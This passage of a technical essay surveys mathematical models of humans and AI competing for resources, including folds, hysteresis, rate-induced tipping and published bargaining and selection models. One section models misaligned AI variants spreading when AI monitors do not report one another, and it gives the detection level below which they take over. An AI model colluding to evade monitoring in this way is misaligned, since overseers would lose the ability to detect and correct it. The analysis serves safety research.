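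The same delay leaves time to reverse the increase. If AI's draw steps up from 0.049 to 0.051 and later drops back to 0.049, people recover as long as they still hold more than 4.29 units, the unstable equilibrium at a draw of 0.049. Their holdings take about 1,110 years to fall to that level. After that, recovery requires a deeper cut. AI's draw must fall below 0.042 if people hold 3 units, below 0.032 if they hold 2, and below 0.018 if they hold 1.

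For a draw that rises and falls smoothly, Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derive a general rule. If a parameter exceeds a fold by at most R and stays above it for a time t, the system escapes tipping when

d · R · t² ≤ 16

The quantity d measures how quickly the system responds near the fold. It is the square of the system's recovery rate from small disturbances, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold. In the fixed-draw model, d is 4r/K, or 0.008. A smooth excursion that peaks at h = 0.051 can therefore last about 1,400 years, and one that peaks at 0.06 can last about 450. The second peak exceeds the threshold by ten times as much, which cuts the permitted time to roughly a third.

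Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, in which the parameter is the share of sunlight the planet reflects. The monsoon shuts down if that share stays above about 0.53. In their simulations, the monsoon recovered when the share went 0.02 over the threshold for 11 units of time, but shut down when the share went 0.03 over for 13.3 units.

The rule assumes a slow change and a small excess. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) confirms it for shallow overshoots but finds that the permitted time falls more steeply for larger ones, so it may be shorter than 450 years. The rule is also hard to use in practice because it requires knowing where the threshold is, and anyone who crossed the threshold by accident probably didn't know.

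### Hysteresis

The fixed-draw model keeps subtracting h even when people have nothing left. To fix this, suppose that people have a protected reserve of 1 unit that AI cannot touch, so AI's draw stops whenever H falls to 1. The model then has a second stable state, in which people have only their reserve.

On a graph with AI's draw, h, along the bottom and human resources up the side, a solid curve of stable equilibria starts at 10 units with no draw and bends down to the right until it reaches 5 units at h = 0.05. There it turns back and continues down to the left as a dashed curve of unstable equilibria, which ends at 1 unit and h = 0.018. A second solid line, the reserve, runs right from that point at a height of 1. The name "fold" comes from the shape of the turn at h = 0.05.

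As AI's draw slowly rises, people move along the upper curve to the nose and then drop to the reserve. If AI's draw then falls back to 0.049, they don't return to 5.71 units. They stay at 1, even at draws of 0.04 and 0.02, because AI takes whatever they regrow above the reserve. They regrow faster than AI takes only once its draw is below 0.018, and then they climb back to 9. Because of this hysteresis, reversing the drop requires cutting AI's draw by almost two thirds, whereas a cut of a few per cent beforehand would have prevented it.

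When the draw is between 0.018 and 0.05, the system is bistable, so people can either prosper or live on a reserve at the same draw. The earlier equations were also bistable under strong competition, but one of their stable states had no AI and the other had no humans, whereas AI is present in both states here.

Without the reserve, no reduction would be enough once people had lost everything, since nothing would be left to grow.

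### Allee effects and fear between two competitors

Chen and colleagues find folds in a full two-species model, in which neither population is fixed. They had animals in mind, so reading the result as one about humans and AI is an analogy. With both populations measured as shares of their carrying capacities, the equations are:

x' = x[(1 − x)(x − p)/(1 + qy) − ay]

y' = by(1 − y − cx)

The first species, x, has an Allee threshold p. It also fears the second species, y, and q sets how much this fear slows x's growth. The parameters a and c measure how much each species harms the other, and b sets how fast y changes.

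If c is below 1, the second species can invade when rare, and at low levels of fear the model has two equilibria with both species present, one stable and one a saddle. As the level of fear, q, rises, the two equilibria approach each other until they merge and vanish. Chen and colleagues simulate the case a = 0.2, c = 0.9 and p = 0.3. The first species is at 96 per cent of its carrying capacity without fear and at 95 per cent when q = 1.1. By their formula, the equilibria merge at q = 3.26, and just below that level the first species is still at 87 per cent. Above it, the first species is extinct in the only stable state.

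The decline before the fold is much smaller here than with the fixed draw, where people lost half of what they had. An observer who saw the first species at nine tenths of its capacity would have little reason to suspect a threshold nearby.

The same model has a transcritical bifurcation when c changes instead. As c rises past 1, the second species can no longer invade, and the stable coexistence equilibrium merges with the state in which the first species lives alone. Past that point, the first species can exclude the second, but it can still die out if the second starts out numerous enough.

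The state without the first species is stable at every level of fear, including none. Removing the fear after a collapse would not bring the species back, because a few survivors would be below their Allee threshold. Even a weak Allee effect has this result here, because when the species is very rare its own growth is close to zero while the harm from its competitor continues at full strength. In the ordinary competition equations, a small human population could recover once AI's carrying capacity fell far enough. With an Allee effect of this form, people could recover only if something first restored a large population or removed most of the AI.

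All of this depends on the Allee effect, and whether human societies have one at a relevant scale is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues cite Atlantic cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, where researchers attribute the risk of extinction to a predator-driven Allee effect. A plausible reason is that a fixed number of predators endangers each fish more when there are fewer fish, much as a fixed draw burdens people more when they have less.

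### Shocks that push a system over the boundary

A system with two stable states can switch from one to the other without any parameter crossing a critical value. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish bifurcation-induced tipping, in which a parameter does cross a critical value, from noise-induced tipping, in which random disturbances push the system out of its stable state.

The last column of the table above gives the size of the sudden loss needed to wipe people out. When AI's draw is 0.018, people hold 9 units and recover from any loss of less than 8. At 0.048 they hold 6 units and don't recover from a loss of more than 2. AI's draw is still below the threshold and may never reach it, but a war or an epidemic that people would have survived at the lower draw could now wipe them out.

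Shocks can also add up. At h = 0.048, a loss of 1.5 units leaves people at 4.5, just above the unstable equilibrium at 4. They recover, but they take about 550 years to get back to 5.5 units, and a second loss of the same size before then would push them below 4. Researchers also try to use this slow recovery near a fold as a warning sign.

The likelihood of such tipping depends on whether disturbances affect people independently or many at once. In the model that Ma and colleagues study, the typical wait for a random switch between two stable states grows exponentially with the number of units. If human misfortunes were independent, a population of billions would practically never tip this way, because the good luck of some would offset the bad luck of others. But wars, epidemics and failed harvests hit many people at once, so their effects do not cancel out. A model that represents chance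 as many small independent events will therefore understate the danger.

### Changes too fast to follow

In rate-induced tipping, the stable equilibrium exists throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow. The system can therefore tip even if no parameter crosses a bifurcation point and no shock occurs.

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this with a stable and an unstable equilibrium that move together at a constant speed. The distance between them never changes, so there is no bifurcation. If the system lags behind the stable equilibrium, it is pulled forward, most strongly when it is halfway between the two. That maximum pull limits how fast the system can follow. If the equilibria move faster than this limit, the system falls further behind until the unstable equilibrium overtakes it, and then it runs away in the other direction.

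Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, give a simple test for whether a system is at risk. If a change will move the unstable equilibrium past the system's present position, the system will tip if the change happens fast enough.

In the fixed-draw model, raising AI's draw passes this test. The stable equilibrium is never below 5 units and the unstable one is never above 5, so even a sudden increase cannot tip the system if the draw stays below 0.05.

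The result is different if AI also makes the economy more productive. Suppose K rises from 10 to 30, so people could in principle hold three times as much, while AI's draw rises from 0.042 to 0.12. The threshold rK/4 also rises, from 0.05 to 0.15, and if K and AI's draw rise in step, the draw stays below the threshold throughout. The stable equilibrium rises from 7 units to 21.7, but the unstable one rises from 3 to 8.3, which is above the 7 units that people held at the start.

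If the change takes 200 years, people have 9.6 units at the end of it and go on to reach 21.7. If it takes 100 years, they have only 7.9, which is too little, and they lose everything over roughly the next three centuries. AI's growth starts and ends at the same points and brings the same benefits in both cases, so the speed of the change determines whether people end up three times richer or with nothing.

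The review by Ritchie and colleagues describes a biological case with a similar structure. Plants grow faster, which gives herbivores more food, while the herbivores' death rate rises. If conditions change slowly, the herbivores increase slightly, but if the same change happens quickly, they die out and only plants remain. Fast reversals can also be dangerous, because in some of these models hurrying back from a threshold causes the tipping it was meant to prevent. The fixed-draw model doesn't have this problem, since cutting AI's draw always lowers the unstable equilibrium.

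Ritchie and colleagues' example from human systems is the English power grid on the night of the 1990 World Cup semi-final (which they call the Euro 1990 semi-final). The operators had prepared for high demand after the match, but they had not expected extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose so quickly that they had too little time to react, and the country narrowly avoided a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the limiting factor was the speed of the rise, not its peak.

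## Where published models of humans and AI place the threshold

Most models written specifically about humans and AI start from production, bargaining or natural selection rather than the competition equations, so their thresholds are values of different quantities. Some of these thresholds are not bifurcations.

### What a machine adds and what it uses

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) models humans and machines in the same way. Both supply work and use part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply. People use food and housing, while machines use electricity, repairs and replacements. Output depends on human work, machine work and a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

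Korinek's "absorption frontier" is the set of combinations of human and machine numbers that an economy can sustain. Machines compete with people for resources when they are not very productive, but more productive machines allow the economy to sustain more people than it could without them.

His presentation gives no numbers, but an invented example shows where the switch comes. Suppose that each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year to keep its numbers constant, and that output is

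10 √(H + gA)

where H is the number of people, A is the number of machines and g is how many workers one machine can replace. The square root reflects the fixed amount of land, which makes each extra worker add less than the one before.

Without machines, this economy sustains 100 people, who produce exactly the 100 units they need. One more worker would add half a unit, so a first machine adds g/2 units and uses 1. The threshold is therefore g = 2, where the machine's extra output just covers its upkeep. Below that, the machine uses more than it adds and leaves less for people, while above it the surplus can feed more people.

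Above that threshold, there can still be too many machines. With g = 4, the economy sustains the most people, 133, when there are 67 machines. Each further machine adds less output than it uses because the amount of land is fixed, and at 400 machines no output is left for people. Korinek argues that such a machine-only economy is feasible.

In Korinek's account, where the economy ends up on the frontier depends on who commands the resources. Machines could gain command within the law, by starting out with property or by being more productive or more patient, or outside it, by outwitting people or using force. He gives computer viruses as an example and notes that machines don't need to be conscious to absorb resources.

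In the invented example, the size of the human population depends on how much land people own. Suppose that workers, human or machine, earn what the last worker adds, that landowners receive the rest, and that each side spends its income on its own kind. If people own all the land, machines stop multiplying at 67, the number at which the human population peaks at 133. If people own half the land, about 93 people remain, and if they own a tenth, 22 remain. They need slightly more than 55 per cent of the land to keep their population at 100, its size without machines. If they own none, they have to live on wages, which fall to an eighth of what a person needs, and they disappear. The human population falls smoothly as people's share of the land falls, so there is no tipping point in ownership.

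Korinek calls the danger a "(Malthusian) race", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until they use up any gain in income per head. In this race, two populations grow while drawing on the same fixed supply of land or energy. According to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article about Korinek's work, superintelligent entities, either machines or artificially enhanced humans, could command so much of the scarce resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence.

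Korinek lists three possible policies: a regular subsistence income, restricted property rights reserved for humans, and steering technological progress. In the invented example, reserving 56 per cent of the land for people would maintain the original human population at g = 4, as long as people could not sell or lose that land.

### A bargain that both sides prefer

Mohseni studies how the two sides divide the resources. In his model, humans and AI bargain over one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and AI gets the rest. The benefit to humans is

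1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their benefit was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. With AI's help s is larger, and people reach the same benefit when sx = 1. They therefore need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before.

In Mohseni's model, AI's output is proportional to its share of resources, provided that people get at least the minimum share x̄ that keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less, AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. When people's share is below x̄, AI produces nothing if θ = 0 and loses no output if θ = 1.

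Suppose that AI has no concern for human welfare. If it takes all the resources and works alone, it produces θ of its full potential. If it leaves people a share x and works with them, it produces 1 − x. It gains from cooperation only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than 1/s. A share that suits both exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s)

If x̄ is 0.05 and AI doubles human productivity (s = 2), people need half the resources, and both sides can gain only while AI is less than 50 per cent independent. If AI instead multiplies productivity by ten (s = 10), people need a tenth of the resources, and the limit rises to 90 per cent. An AI that is 70 per cent independent will give up at most 30 per cent of the resources, which is enough for both sides to gain when s = 10 but not when s = 2.

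The condition depends on what fraction of its output AI would keep if people stopped cooperating. AI's capability doesn't appear in it, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with people and without them. Higher human productivity can raise the limit to at most 95 per cent in this example, because AI must still leave people the minimum share of 0.05. A fully independent AI that doesn't care about people loses whatever it leaves them and gains nothing in return.

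This threshold comes from a static bargain, so it is not a bifurcation. The model has no growth equation for humans or their resources, and no equilibrium loses stability. As θ rises, the range of deals that benefit both sides shrinks to nothing, and the largest benefit people can get falls smoothly below its pre-AI level.

People may be worse off than they were before AI even when θ is well below the limit. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and people could then have less than they did before AI, for example because AI outbids them for land and energy. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power gives people either this fallback or the minimum that keeps them useful, whichever is more. With s = 10 and x̄ = 0.05, the minimum gives them 62 per cent of their pre-AI benefit. If their fallback is 20 per cent of that benefit, their share drops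 from 62 to 20 per cent when θ passes 95 per cent, because AI then no longer gains by giving them the minimum. The drop is sudden only because the model assumes that AI's need for people ends abruptly at exactly x̄.

Mohseni follows one hypothetical path along which AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, with s = 3. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until AI is 67 per cent independent, but once AI is about 34 per cent independent, the deal they reach leaves people worse off than before AI. He also solves the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefits both sides exists in 62 per cent of them, but people and AI reach one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

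People have other leverage if they can damage AI when bargaining fails. If AI is fully independent and s = 10, people can keep the tenth they need only if they can destroy more than a tenth of what AI could produce. As AI grows more capable, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of what it could produce. Such a deal would not be mutualism in Mohseni's sense, since AI would be better off without people.

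### Limited computing and the energy exception

Mohseni discusses Noah Smith's argument that people will keep well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. Suppose a unit of computing earns $100 an hour designing medicines and could do in half an hour the bookkeeping a person does in an hour. Using it for that bookkeeping would give up $50 worth of medicine design, so an employer would rather pay a person any wage up to $50 an hour, even though AI is faster at both jobs.

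This works only while computing is scarce. If a firm can turn energy into more computing at $2 an hour, replacing the bookkeeper costs $1, and no employer will pay more than that. Mohseni cites economic models in which, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. Smith's exception, in which starving people is profitable, applies once the energy and land that support a person would earn more if used for computing.

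The models therefore differ in what limits the amount of AI. If a shortage of chips limits it, AI has its own limit and takes little that people need. If energy limits it, people and AI depend on the same resource, as in the R* model, where only one of them survives.

Mohseni also thinks that comparative advantage is not enough to show that people will be better off than before AI. It shows only that they add something, so that θ is less than 1. To be better off, what they add must be worth more than the share they need, and they must be hard to replace with other people. If AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until each receives only its fallback. In the bookkeeping example, the wage gets close to $50 only if bookkeepers are scarce.

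### An AI that cares, and one that spreads

If exchange can't protect people, AI's concern for them might. Mohseni represents it by the weight that AI places on human welfare, from 0 to 1. For a fully independent AI with capability κ, that weight must be at least

(κ/s) / (κ/s + 0.63)

With s = 10, the required weight is 0.94 for a capability of 100 and 0.994 for a capability of 1,000. Mohseni cautions that these numbers depend on the units used to measure the two sides' benefits. He also assumes that AI's goals are insatiable, so it always has a valuable use for more resources. If human productivity rose as fast as AI's capability, κ/s would stay constant, and so would the required weight.

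This answers one objection to Mohseni's argument, that growth will make people cheap to keep. He agrees that it might, but points out that low cost alone gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them. Another objection is that an AI with no need for people could leave them alone. He accepts this too, provided the AI doesn't want anything people have.

His paper also contains a real growth equation, for the spread of misaligned AI variants among aligned ones. An aligned variant leaves a share x_a of its resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything and grows faster. Monitors detect misaligned variants with some probability and remove part of their resources. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and misaligned ones don't report each other, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With z for the misaligned share of the population and S for the average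 loss a misaligned variant suffers when it is rare, the equation is:

z' = z(1 − z)(x_a − S(1 − z))

Suppose that aligned variants leave people 10 per cent, and that monitors initially detect half of the misaligned variants and take 40 per cent of what the detected ones have. Misaligned variants then initially lose an average of 20 per cent, which is S. They die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above half, so the system is bistable. If initial detection falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the dividing point falls from a half to a sixth. At 25 per cent detection, the dividing point reaches zero and even a single misaligned variant can spread.

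At that point, a transcritical bifurcation occurs as the unstable equilibrium meets the state with no misaligned variants. It is the abrupt kind that strong competition produces. The competitors are two kinds of AI, and people are affected because the winner leaves them nothing. Using monitors from outside the AI population would remove the bistability, because detection would no longer depend on how many AIs were misaligned.

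### Shocks, repairs and a narrow margin

Mohseni takes AI's concern for people as given, except in this last equation. Lo and Zhao ask how much help for people natural selection would favour, and whether that amount would be enough.

In this model, AI is divided into lineages, which are groups of compute units that share a model family or training recipe. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from three months to a year, a unit either acts in a self-directed way, putting everything it earns into making more units, or acts in an aligned way, spending a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people. A lineage's aligned share, f, is the fraction of its units that act in the aligned way, and new units inherit this share.

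Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But each cycle carries a probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a failure of shared infrastructure or a coordinated shutdown. Few units survive such a shock unless someone restores them. If people restore only the units that helped them, the lineage recovers through its aligned share.

If p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, a shock comes once in 50 cycles on average and helping reduces a unit's earnings by a tenth. In the first case, AI cannot repair itself. A lineage with no aligned units grows fastest until the first shock and then disappears. With an aligned share of 0.2, the lineage loses 2 per cent of its growth in a normal cycle. Raising the share to 0.4 would reduce growth by another 2 per cent. It would also double the number of survivors, but a doubling once in 50 cycles adds only about 1.4 per cent a cycle.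 Cutting the share to 0.1 would add 1 per cent to growth but halve the number of survivors, which takes away about 1.4 per cent a cycle. The best share is therefore 0.2, which is p/c.

An AI lineage that can repair itself needs less of this insurance. With h_A for its own restoration capacity and h_H for the human one, the share that selection favours under perfect targeting is

f = p/c − (1 − p) h_A/h_H

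or zero if this is negative. In the example, alignment disappears once AI's own capacity reaches about 20 per cent of the human one.

The human population may start to decline before that. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The required share, f_req, is the aligned share at which human growth would be zero once AI is extremely abundant. A required share of 0.1 is fairly optimistic because, if AI's influence has no upper limit, it means that a unit of aligned activity raises human growth nine times as much as a unit of self-directed activity lowers it. If the two effects were equally strong, the required share would be 0.5, which the aligned share cannot reach here.

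For the favoured share to exceed 0.1, AI's self-repair capacity must stay below a limit that Lo and Zhao call h_req. With perfect targeting it is

h_req = (p/c − f_req)/(1 − p) = (0.2 − 0.1)/0.98 ≈ 0.102

When AI's own capacity is 10 per cent of human capacity, selection favours an aligned share of 0.102, and both populations grow without limit. At 11 per cent, selection favours a share of 0.092, and the human population eventually goes to zero. This outcome requires that AI can outgrow people without their help. If human restoration brings back one unit for each aligned unit hit by a shock, AI meets this condition by growing only about 5 per cent in a normal cycle, plus a little to keep ahead of human growth.

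Near the threshold, human population growth changes less than the contrast between the outcomes suggests. Suppose that, when AI is extremely abundant, growth per generation is 100 percentage points higher with wholly aligned AI than with wholly self-directed AI. The population then grows by 0.2 per cent per generation at a ratio of 10 per cent and shrinks by 0.8 per cent at 11 per cent. At that rate of decline, it would halve in about 90 generations.

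This threshold is where the human growth rate changes from positive to negative. The change happens whatever the initial populations, so the model has no bistability. It also has no carrying capacities, and "coexistence" on the favourable side of the threshold means that both populations grow without limit.

### What could move the limit

The limit of 10.2 per cent assumes that people always restore the right units. If AI's self-repair capacity is 5 per cent of the human capacity, people must treat at least 96 per cent of units correctly, restoring the aligned ones and leaving the others unrestored, to keep the aligned share above 0.1.

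It also assumes that people help AI only after shocks. If people also reward aligned units in normal times, with a bonus at least as large as the cost of helping, selection favours full alignment and the threshold disappears. In the example, a perfectly targeted bonus of a tenth of a unit's earnings would be enough. This assumption matters a lot because companies and customers already pay for AI services they find useful. However, those payments would remove the threshold only if they rewarded services for benefiting people rather than for selling well.

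Lo and Zhao note that the result also depends on how a cycle is defined, because p and c apply to one cycle. If the same risk of shocks were spread over cycles half as long, p would fall to about 0.01. If helping still took a tenth of a unit's earnings, the aligned share could then no longer exceed 0.1, even without self-repair.

AI may also become able to repair itself by investing in that ability. In the example, a lineage spends 2 per cent of its normal earnings on protection against shocks, either by helping people or by building its own repair systems, whichever gives more restoration per unit spent. When its own repair systems start to give more, the aligned share drops immediately from 0.2 to zero, although the lineage still spends the same 2 per cent. This drop resembles the sudden switch under the R* rule.

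People's capacity to restore AI may not keep up with AI's growth. Suppose that AI has 5 per cent of people's capacity to restore it, and that people can restore only a fixed total number of units. When the AI population has doubled, each unit gets half as much human help and the ratio reaches 10 per cent. If the population then grows by another tenth, the ratio rises to 11 per cent, even though AI has not improved. Lo and Zhao prove that under this fixed limit, if AI can outgrow people unaided, people disappear whenever the required share is above zero. A software patch, by contrast, can restore any number of copies, so AI's growth would not dilute human help. It therefore matters whether future failures would resemble software bugs or broken hardware.

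### When each population changes the other's prospects

In another version of the model, people's capacity to restore AI grows with their number, while AI's own capacity stays fixed. Human population growth therefore makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and greater alignment helps the population grow further. The loop also works in reverse, because AI has less reason to help a shrinking population.

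Lo and Zhao simulate this with more frequent shocks (p = 0.10), a higher cost of helping (c = 0.20) and a required aligned share of 0.32. By their formula, AI's own capacity must fall below about 17 per cent of human capacity for the aligned share to reach 0.32, and it starts above that level. The human population can still grow at first because there is little AI to harm it, so the outcome depends on whether people become numerous enough before AI becomes abundant.

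In one simulation, five shocks hit AI during the first human generation and slowed its growth. The aligned share passed 0.32 in the fourth generation, and the human population kept growing without limit. In another simulation with the same parameters and starting populations, only one shock hit AI in the first generation. AI grew faster, human growth turned negative, the aligned share fell to zero, and the human population declined towards extinction. People won this race within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks.

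This is bistability in a loose sense, since the same parameters allow two self-reinforcing outcomes, although one of them is endless growth rather than an equilibrium. Unlike in noise-induced tipping, chance determines which outcome the populations move towards in the first place. The 52 per cent figure holds for one set of parameters and one starting point, so it can't be used to estimate the actual odds.

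A model of human behaviour in the same paper is bistable in the ordinary sense. Checking which AI units deserve restoration takes effort, and people who don't check may still benefit. If alignment benefits everyone equally, those who check always do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out. If those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, there can be a critical mass of checkers above which checking produces enough alignment to be worth the effort and spreads to everyone, and below which both checking and alignment disappear.

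The dangerous feedback can occur only if AI can repair itself. If it can't, a decline in the human population leaves AI more exposed to shocks, and the AI population falls too. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then cannot go to zero if AI's influence on human growth has an upper limit. In their simulation of this case, the human population declined, AI collapsed, the human population recovered, and AI started growing again.

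### How far to trust these thresholds

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the parameters. The result depends largely on the values assumed. When they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, always assuming that AI could not repair itself, the aligned share was high enough for people in 2.4 per cent of them. That figure rose to 99.7 per cent with more frequent shocks, better targeting, cheaper help and a lower required share together, and to 36 per cent with the original ranges plus a normal-time reward of 20 per cent of earnings.

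The paper also mentions several simplifications. Most of its analysis of the two populations together assumes that the aligned share of AI moves immediately to the level selection favours. In three simulated cases that began with mostly aligned AI, the typical time to come close to that level was between 12 and 45 human generations. AI could therefore look safely aligned for centuries while selection slowly eroded its alignment. The model also reduces human institutions to two types of people, and it defines alignment by what AI does, so it leaves out AI systems that plan ahead or deceive.

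Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI lowers human growth, rather than deriving this effect from production, consumption or the allocation of resources. This is the most important limit when applying their model to a contest over energy and materials. Their threshold gives the amount of help people would need to offset the harm, but the size of the harm has to come from another model, such as one of competition for a shared resource.

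The model also assumes that the units of a lineage choose their actions independently, so some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao work out the case in which all units of a lineage act identically in each cycle. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, it favours full alignment only if AI's self-repair capacity is below about 0.6 per cent of the human one. Copies of one AI model given the same instructions may well behave alike, so the limit of 10.2 per cent, which assumes independent choices, could be far too high.

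### A stability proof that doesn't protect people

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes that humans and AI can live together if institutions govern a relationship that benefits both. The model follows the physical viability, trust and social legitimacy of every human and AI agent, along with how freely each AI develops. Reduced to a single variable x, its equation is

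x' = B − (q + g + k − m)x − νx³

B is outside support, q is natural damping, g is governance, k is a penalty for conflict, and m is the strength of mutual benefit. The last term stops x from growing without limit. Chakraborty proves that if q + g + k is greater than m, there is exactly one equilibrium and the system reaches it from any starting point. The corresponding condition in the full model is that the weakest combined damping exceeds the strongest mutual benefit.

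If the condition fails, the model can have several equilibria. For example, when m exceeds the other three by 1, ν is 1 and B is 0.2, the single-variable version has stable equilibria at about 1.09 and −0.88 and an unstable one at −0.21. If B rises above 0.385, the two lower equilibria meet and vanish in a fold. This kind of tipping therefore cannot happen when the condition holds.

But stability here is a poor measure of how people fare. Chakraborty counts every equilibrium as coexistence, including one where human viability is zero or negative. The conflict penalty also adds to stability. If x settles at 1 without conflict, a large enough penalty can bring it down to 0.1, and the system then returns to that lower value faster after a disturbance. The numbers of humans and AI agents are fixed from the start, so neither can displace the other. Chakraborty also reports simulations in which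 too little governance can lead to domination and too much can suppress AI's development, but the proof cannot establish that people survive.

### The thresholds compared

The models conflict less than their different thresholds suggest, because each holds fixed something that another varies. For instance, Korinek's frontier takes ownership as given, while Mohseni's bargain determines who gets what but leaves out population growth.

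| Model | Critical parameter | Type of transition | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Machine productivity, at the point where a machine's extra output equals its upkeep | Machines switch from competing with people to supporting them; no bifurcation shown | Land or energy is fixed, and command over resources decides who benefits |
| Mohseni, bargaining | AI's independence, at 1 − max(x̄, 1/s) | The range of mutually beneficial deals shrinks to nothing; static, so not a bifurcation | AI doesn't care about people |
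| Mohseni, AI variants | Expected penalty for misaligned AI, at the share that aligned AI leaves to people | Abrupt transcritical bifurcation, with bistability when penalties are higher | The monitors belong to the AI population they monitor |
| Lo and Zhao, fixed human capacity | AI's self-repair relative to human restoration, at 10.2 per cent in the worked example | Sign change of the human growth rate | People help AI only after shocks, and AI can outgrow them unaided |
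| Lo and Zhao, human capacity that grows with population | The same ratio, at about 17 per cent in the simulations | Two self-reinforcing outcomes, with chance deciding between them | One repair can serve any number of AI units |
| Lo and Zhao, human checking | Share of people who check which AI to restore | Bistability with a critical mass | People who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves |
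| Chakraborty | Damping, governance and conflict penalty relative to mutual benefit | From one equilibrium to possibly several | The numbers of humans and AI agents never change |

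## Structural instability: how small changes to the equations move or remove the threshold

In the weak-competition example, people lose everything when AI's carrying capacity, K_A, reaches 20. If they receive a steady transfer worth 0.01 per cent of their original resources a year, that threshold disappears. If they instead lose that amount each year, the threshold moves to 17.55 and their decline ends in a sudden collapse. The competition equations include no such transfer or loss, though nobody could rule out one that small by observation.

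### What structural stability means

A system of equations is structurally stable if its trajectories change only a little when the equations change a little. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, recount how the Soviet mathematicians Andronov and Pontryagin made this idea precise in 1937 for two changing quantities:

x' = P(x, y)

y' = Q(x, y)

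A system is structurally stable if, for any tolerance, adding a small enough smooth function to the right-hand side of each equation gives trajectories that can be turned into the original ones by moving every point less than that tolerance. Andronov and Pontryagin stated two conditions for this. Small disturbances near every equilibrium and every repeating cycle must grow or shrink at nonzero rates, and no trajectory may run from one saddle to another. Their proof had problems, and Peixoto and Peixoto published a different one in 1959. In 1962 Peixoto showed that, for flows on closed surfaces, any system that fails these conditions has structurally stable systems arbitrarily close to it.

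The weak-competition equations meet the conditions for structural stability at K_A = 18 and K_A = 22, but not at K_A = 20, where the human invasion growth rate is zero. A value of K_A picked at random would almost never be exactly 20, but if a growing AI sector raises K_A from 18 to 22, K_A has to pass through 20. What happens there depends on terms that the equations omit.

Structural instability differs from uncertainty about parameters. Better measurements of a and K_H bring the model closer to the truth if its equations have the right form, but as Frigg and colleagues point out, no set of parameter values can correct the wrong form. For example, the competition equations always give zero growth when people have nothing, so no choice of a or K_H can represent a transfer to them.

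Structural instability also differs from chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting points grow rapidly under the same equations. Two populations that change continuously under fixed equations cannot behave chaotically, but their threshold can still be structurally unstable.

### Adding one small term

Near the point of displacement, the human equation takes a simple form if AI stays at its equilibrium:

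x' = mx − x²

Here x is the human population or its resources, in units that make the crowding term exactly x², and m is the human invasion growth rate, which falls as K_A rises. People settle at x = m while m is positive and at zero otherwise. Now add a constant e, which is positive for support that arrives however little people have and negative for a fixed loss:

x' = mx − x² + e

The equilibria are

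x = (m ± √(m² + 4e))/2

and the one with the plus sign is stable wherever it exists.

| m | People settle at, e = 0 | e = 0.01 | e = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | no equilibrium |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | no equilibrium |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | no equilibrium |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | no equilibrium |

With e = 0.01 there is no bifurcation, and people's holdings shrink towards zero as m falls but never reach it. With e = −0.01 the square root has no real value when m is between −0.2 and 0.2, and below that range both equilibria are negative. So a fold appears at m = 0.2, where people's holdings drop from 0.1 to zero. The threshold has moved by 0.2, twenty times the size of the added term.

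In general, the fold lies at m = 2√|e|. If e is −0.0001, the threshold moves by 0.02, which is 200 times the size of the added term. The shift shrinks with e, but much more slowly.

A threshold that is already a fold is far less sensitive to small changes in the equations than one where two equilibria cross smoothly at zero. In the fixed-draw model, people collapse when AI's draw exceeds 0.05 units a year. A constant transfer of 0.001 moves that threshold by the same amount, to 0.051.

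The opening numbers come from the same calculation in ordinary units. In the weak-competition example, let people's resources grow at up to 2 per cent a year, and let s be the yearly transfer. With AI at its equilibrium,

H' = H(m − 0.0015H) + s, where m = 0.02(1 − K_A/20)

People began with 10 units. If they receive a transfer of 0.001 units a year, they hold 0.82 units at the old threshold of K_A = 20, 0.39 at K_A = 22 and 0.1 at K_A = 30. If they instead lose 0.001 units a year, they still hold 0.82 units just below K_A = 17.55 but nothing above it.

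The fixed loss that people can bear shrinks as K_A approaches the threshold at 20, in proportion to the square of the remaining distance. At K_A = 10, coexistence survives a loss of up to 0.0167 units a year. At K_A = 18, the limit is 0.00067, one twenty-fifth as much. The equations are therefore least trustworthy near the threshold, where they are of most interest.

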